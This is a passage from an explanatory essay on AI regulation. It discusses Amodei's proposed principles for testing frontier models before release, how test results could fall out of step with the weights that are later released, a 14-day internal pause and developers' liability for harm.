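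*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes a proposal under which companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or started using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

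That last power would give AI something like the FAA's final check on an aircraft, but it would not by itself tie the tests to the released weights. An official could approve the June model based on the 1 June results, just as the FAA approved the 737 MAX without fully understanding MCAS. The law would also have to require the developer to identify the version tested, report later changes and retest if those changes passed a set threshold.

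Amodei's triggers refer to new models, so the developer would need a new assessment on 2 June only if two weeks of further training produced a new model. Otherwise, embedded evaluators would be the most likely people to notice the gain before release.

His speed limit might also leave more time for testing. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models. The pause restricts the model's use inside the company but does not delay its sale. A 14-day pause before release would nearly cover the 15-day retest in the example.

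Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised to act on AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the Trump administration to veto anything they passed.

Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Under that rule, a developer that filed an accurate report on the 1 June checkpoint could still face a lawsuit over the model it released on 22 June.
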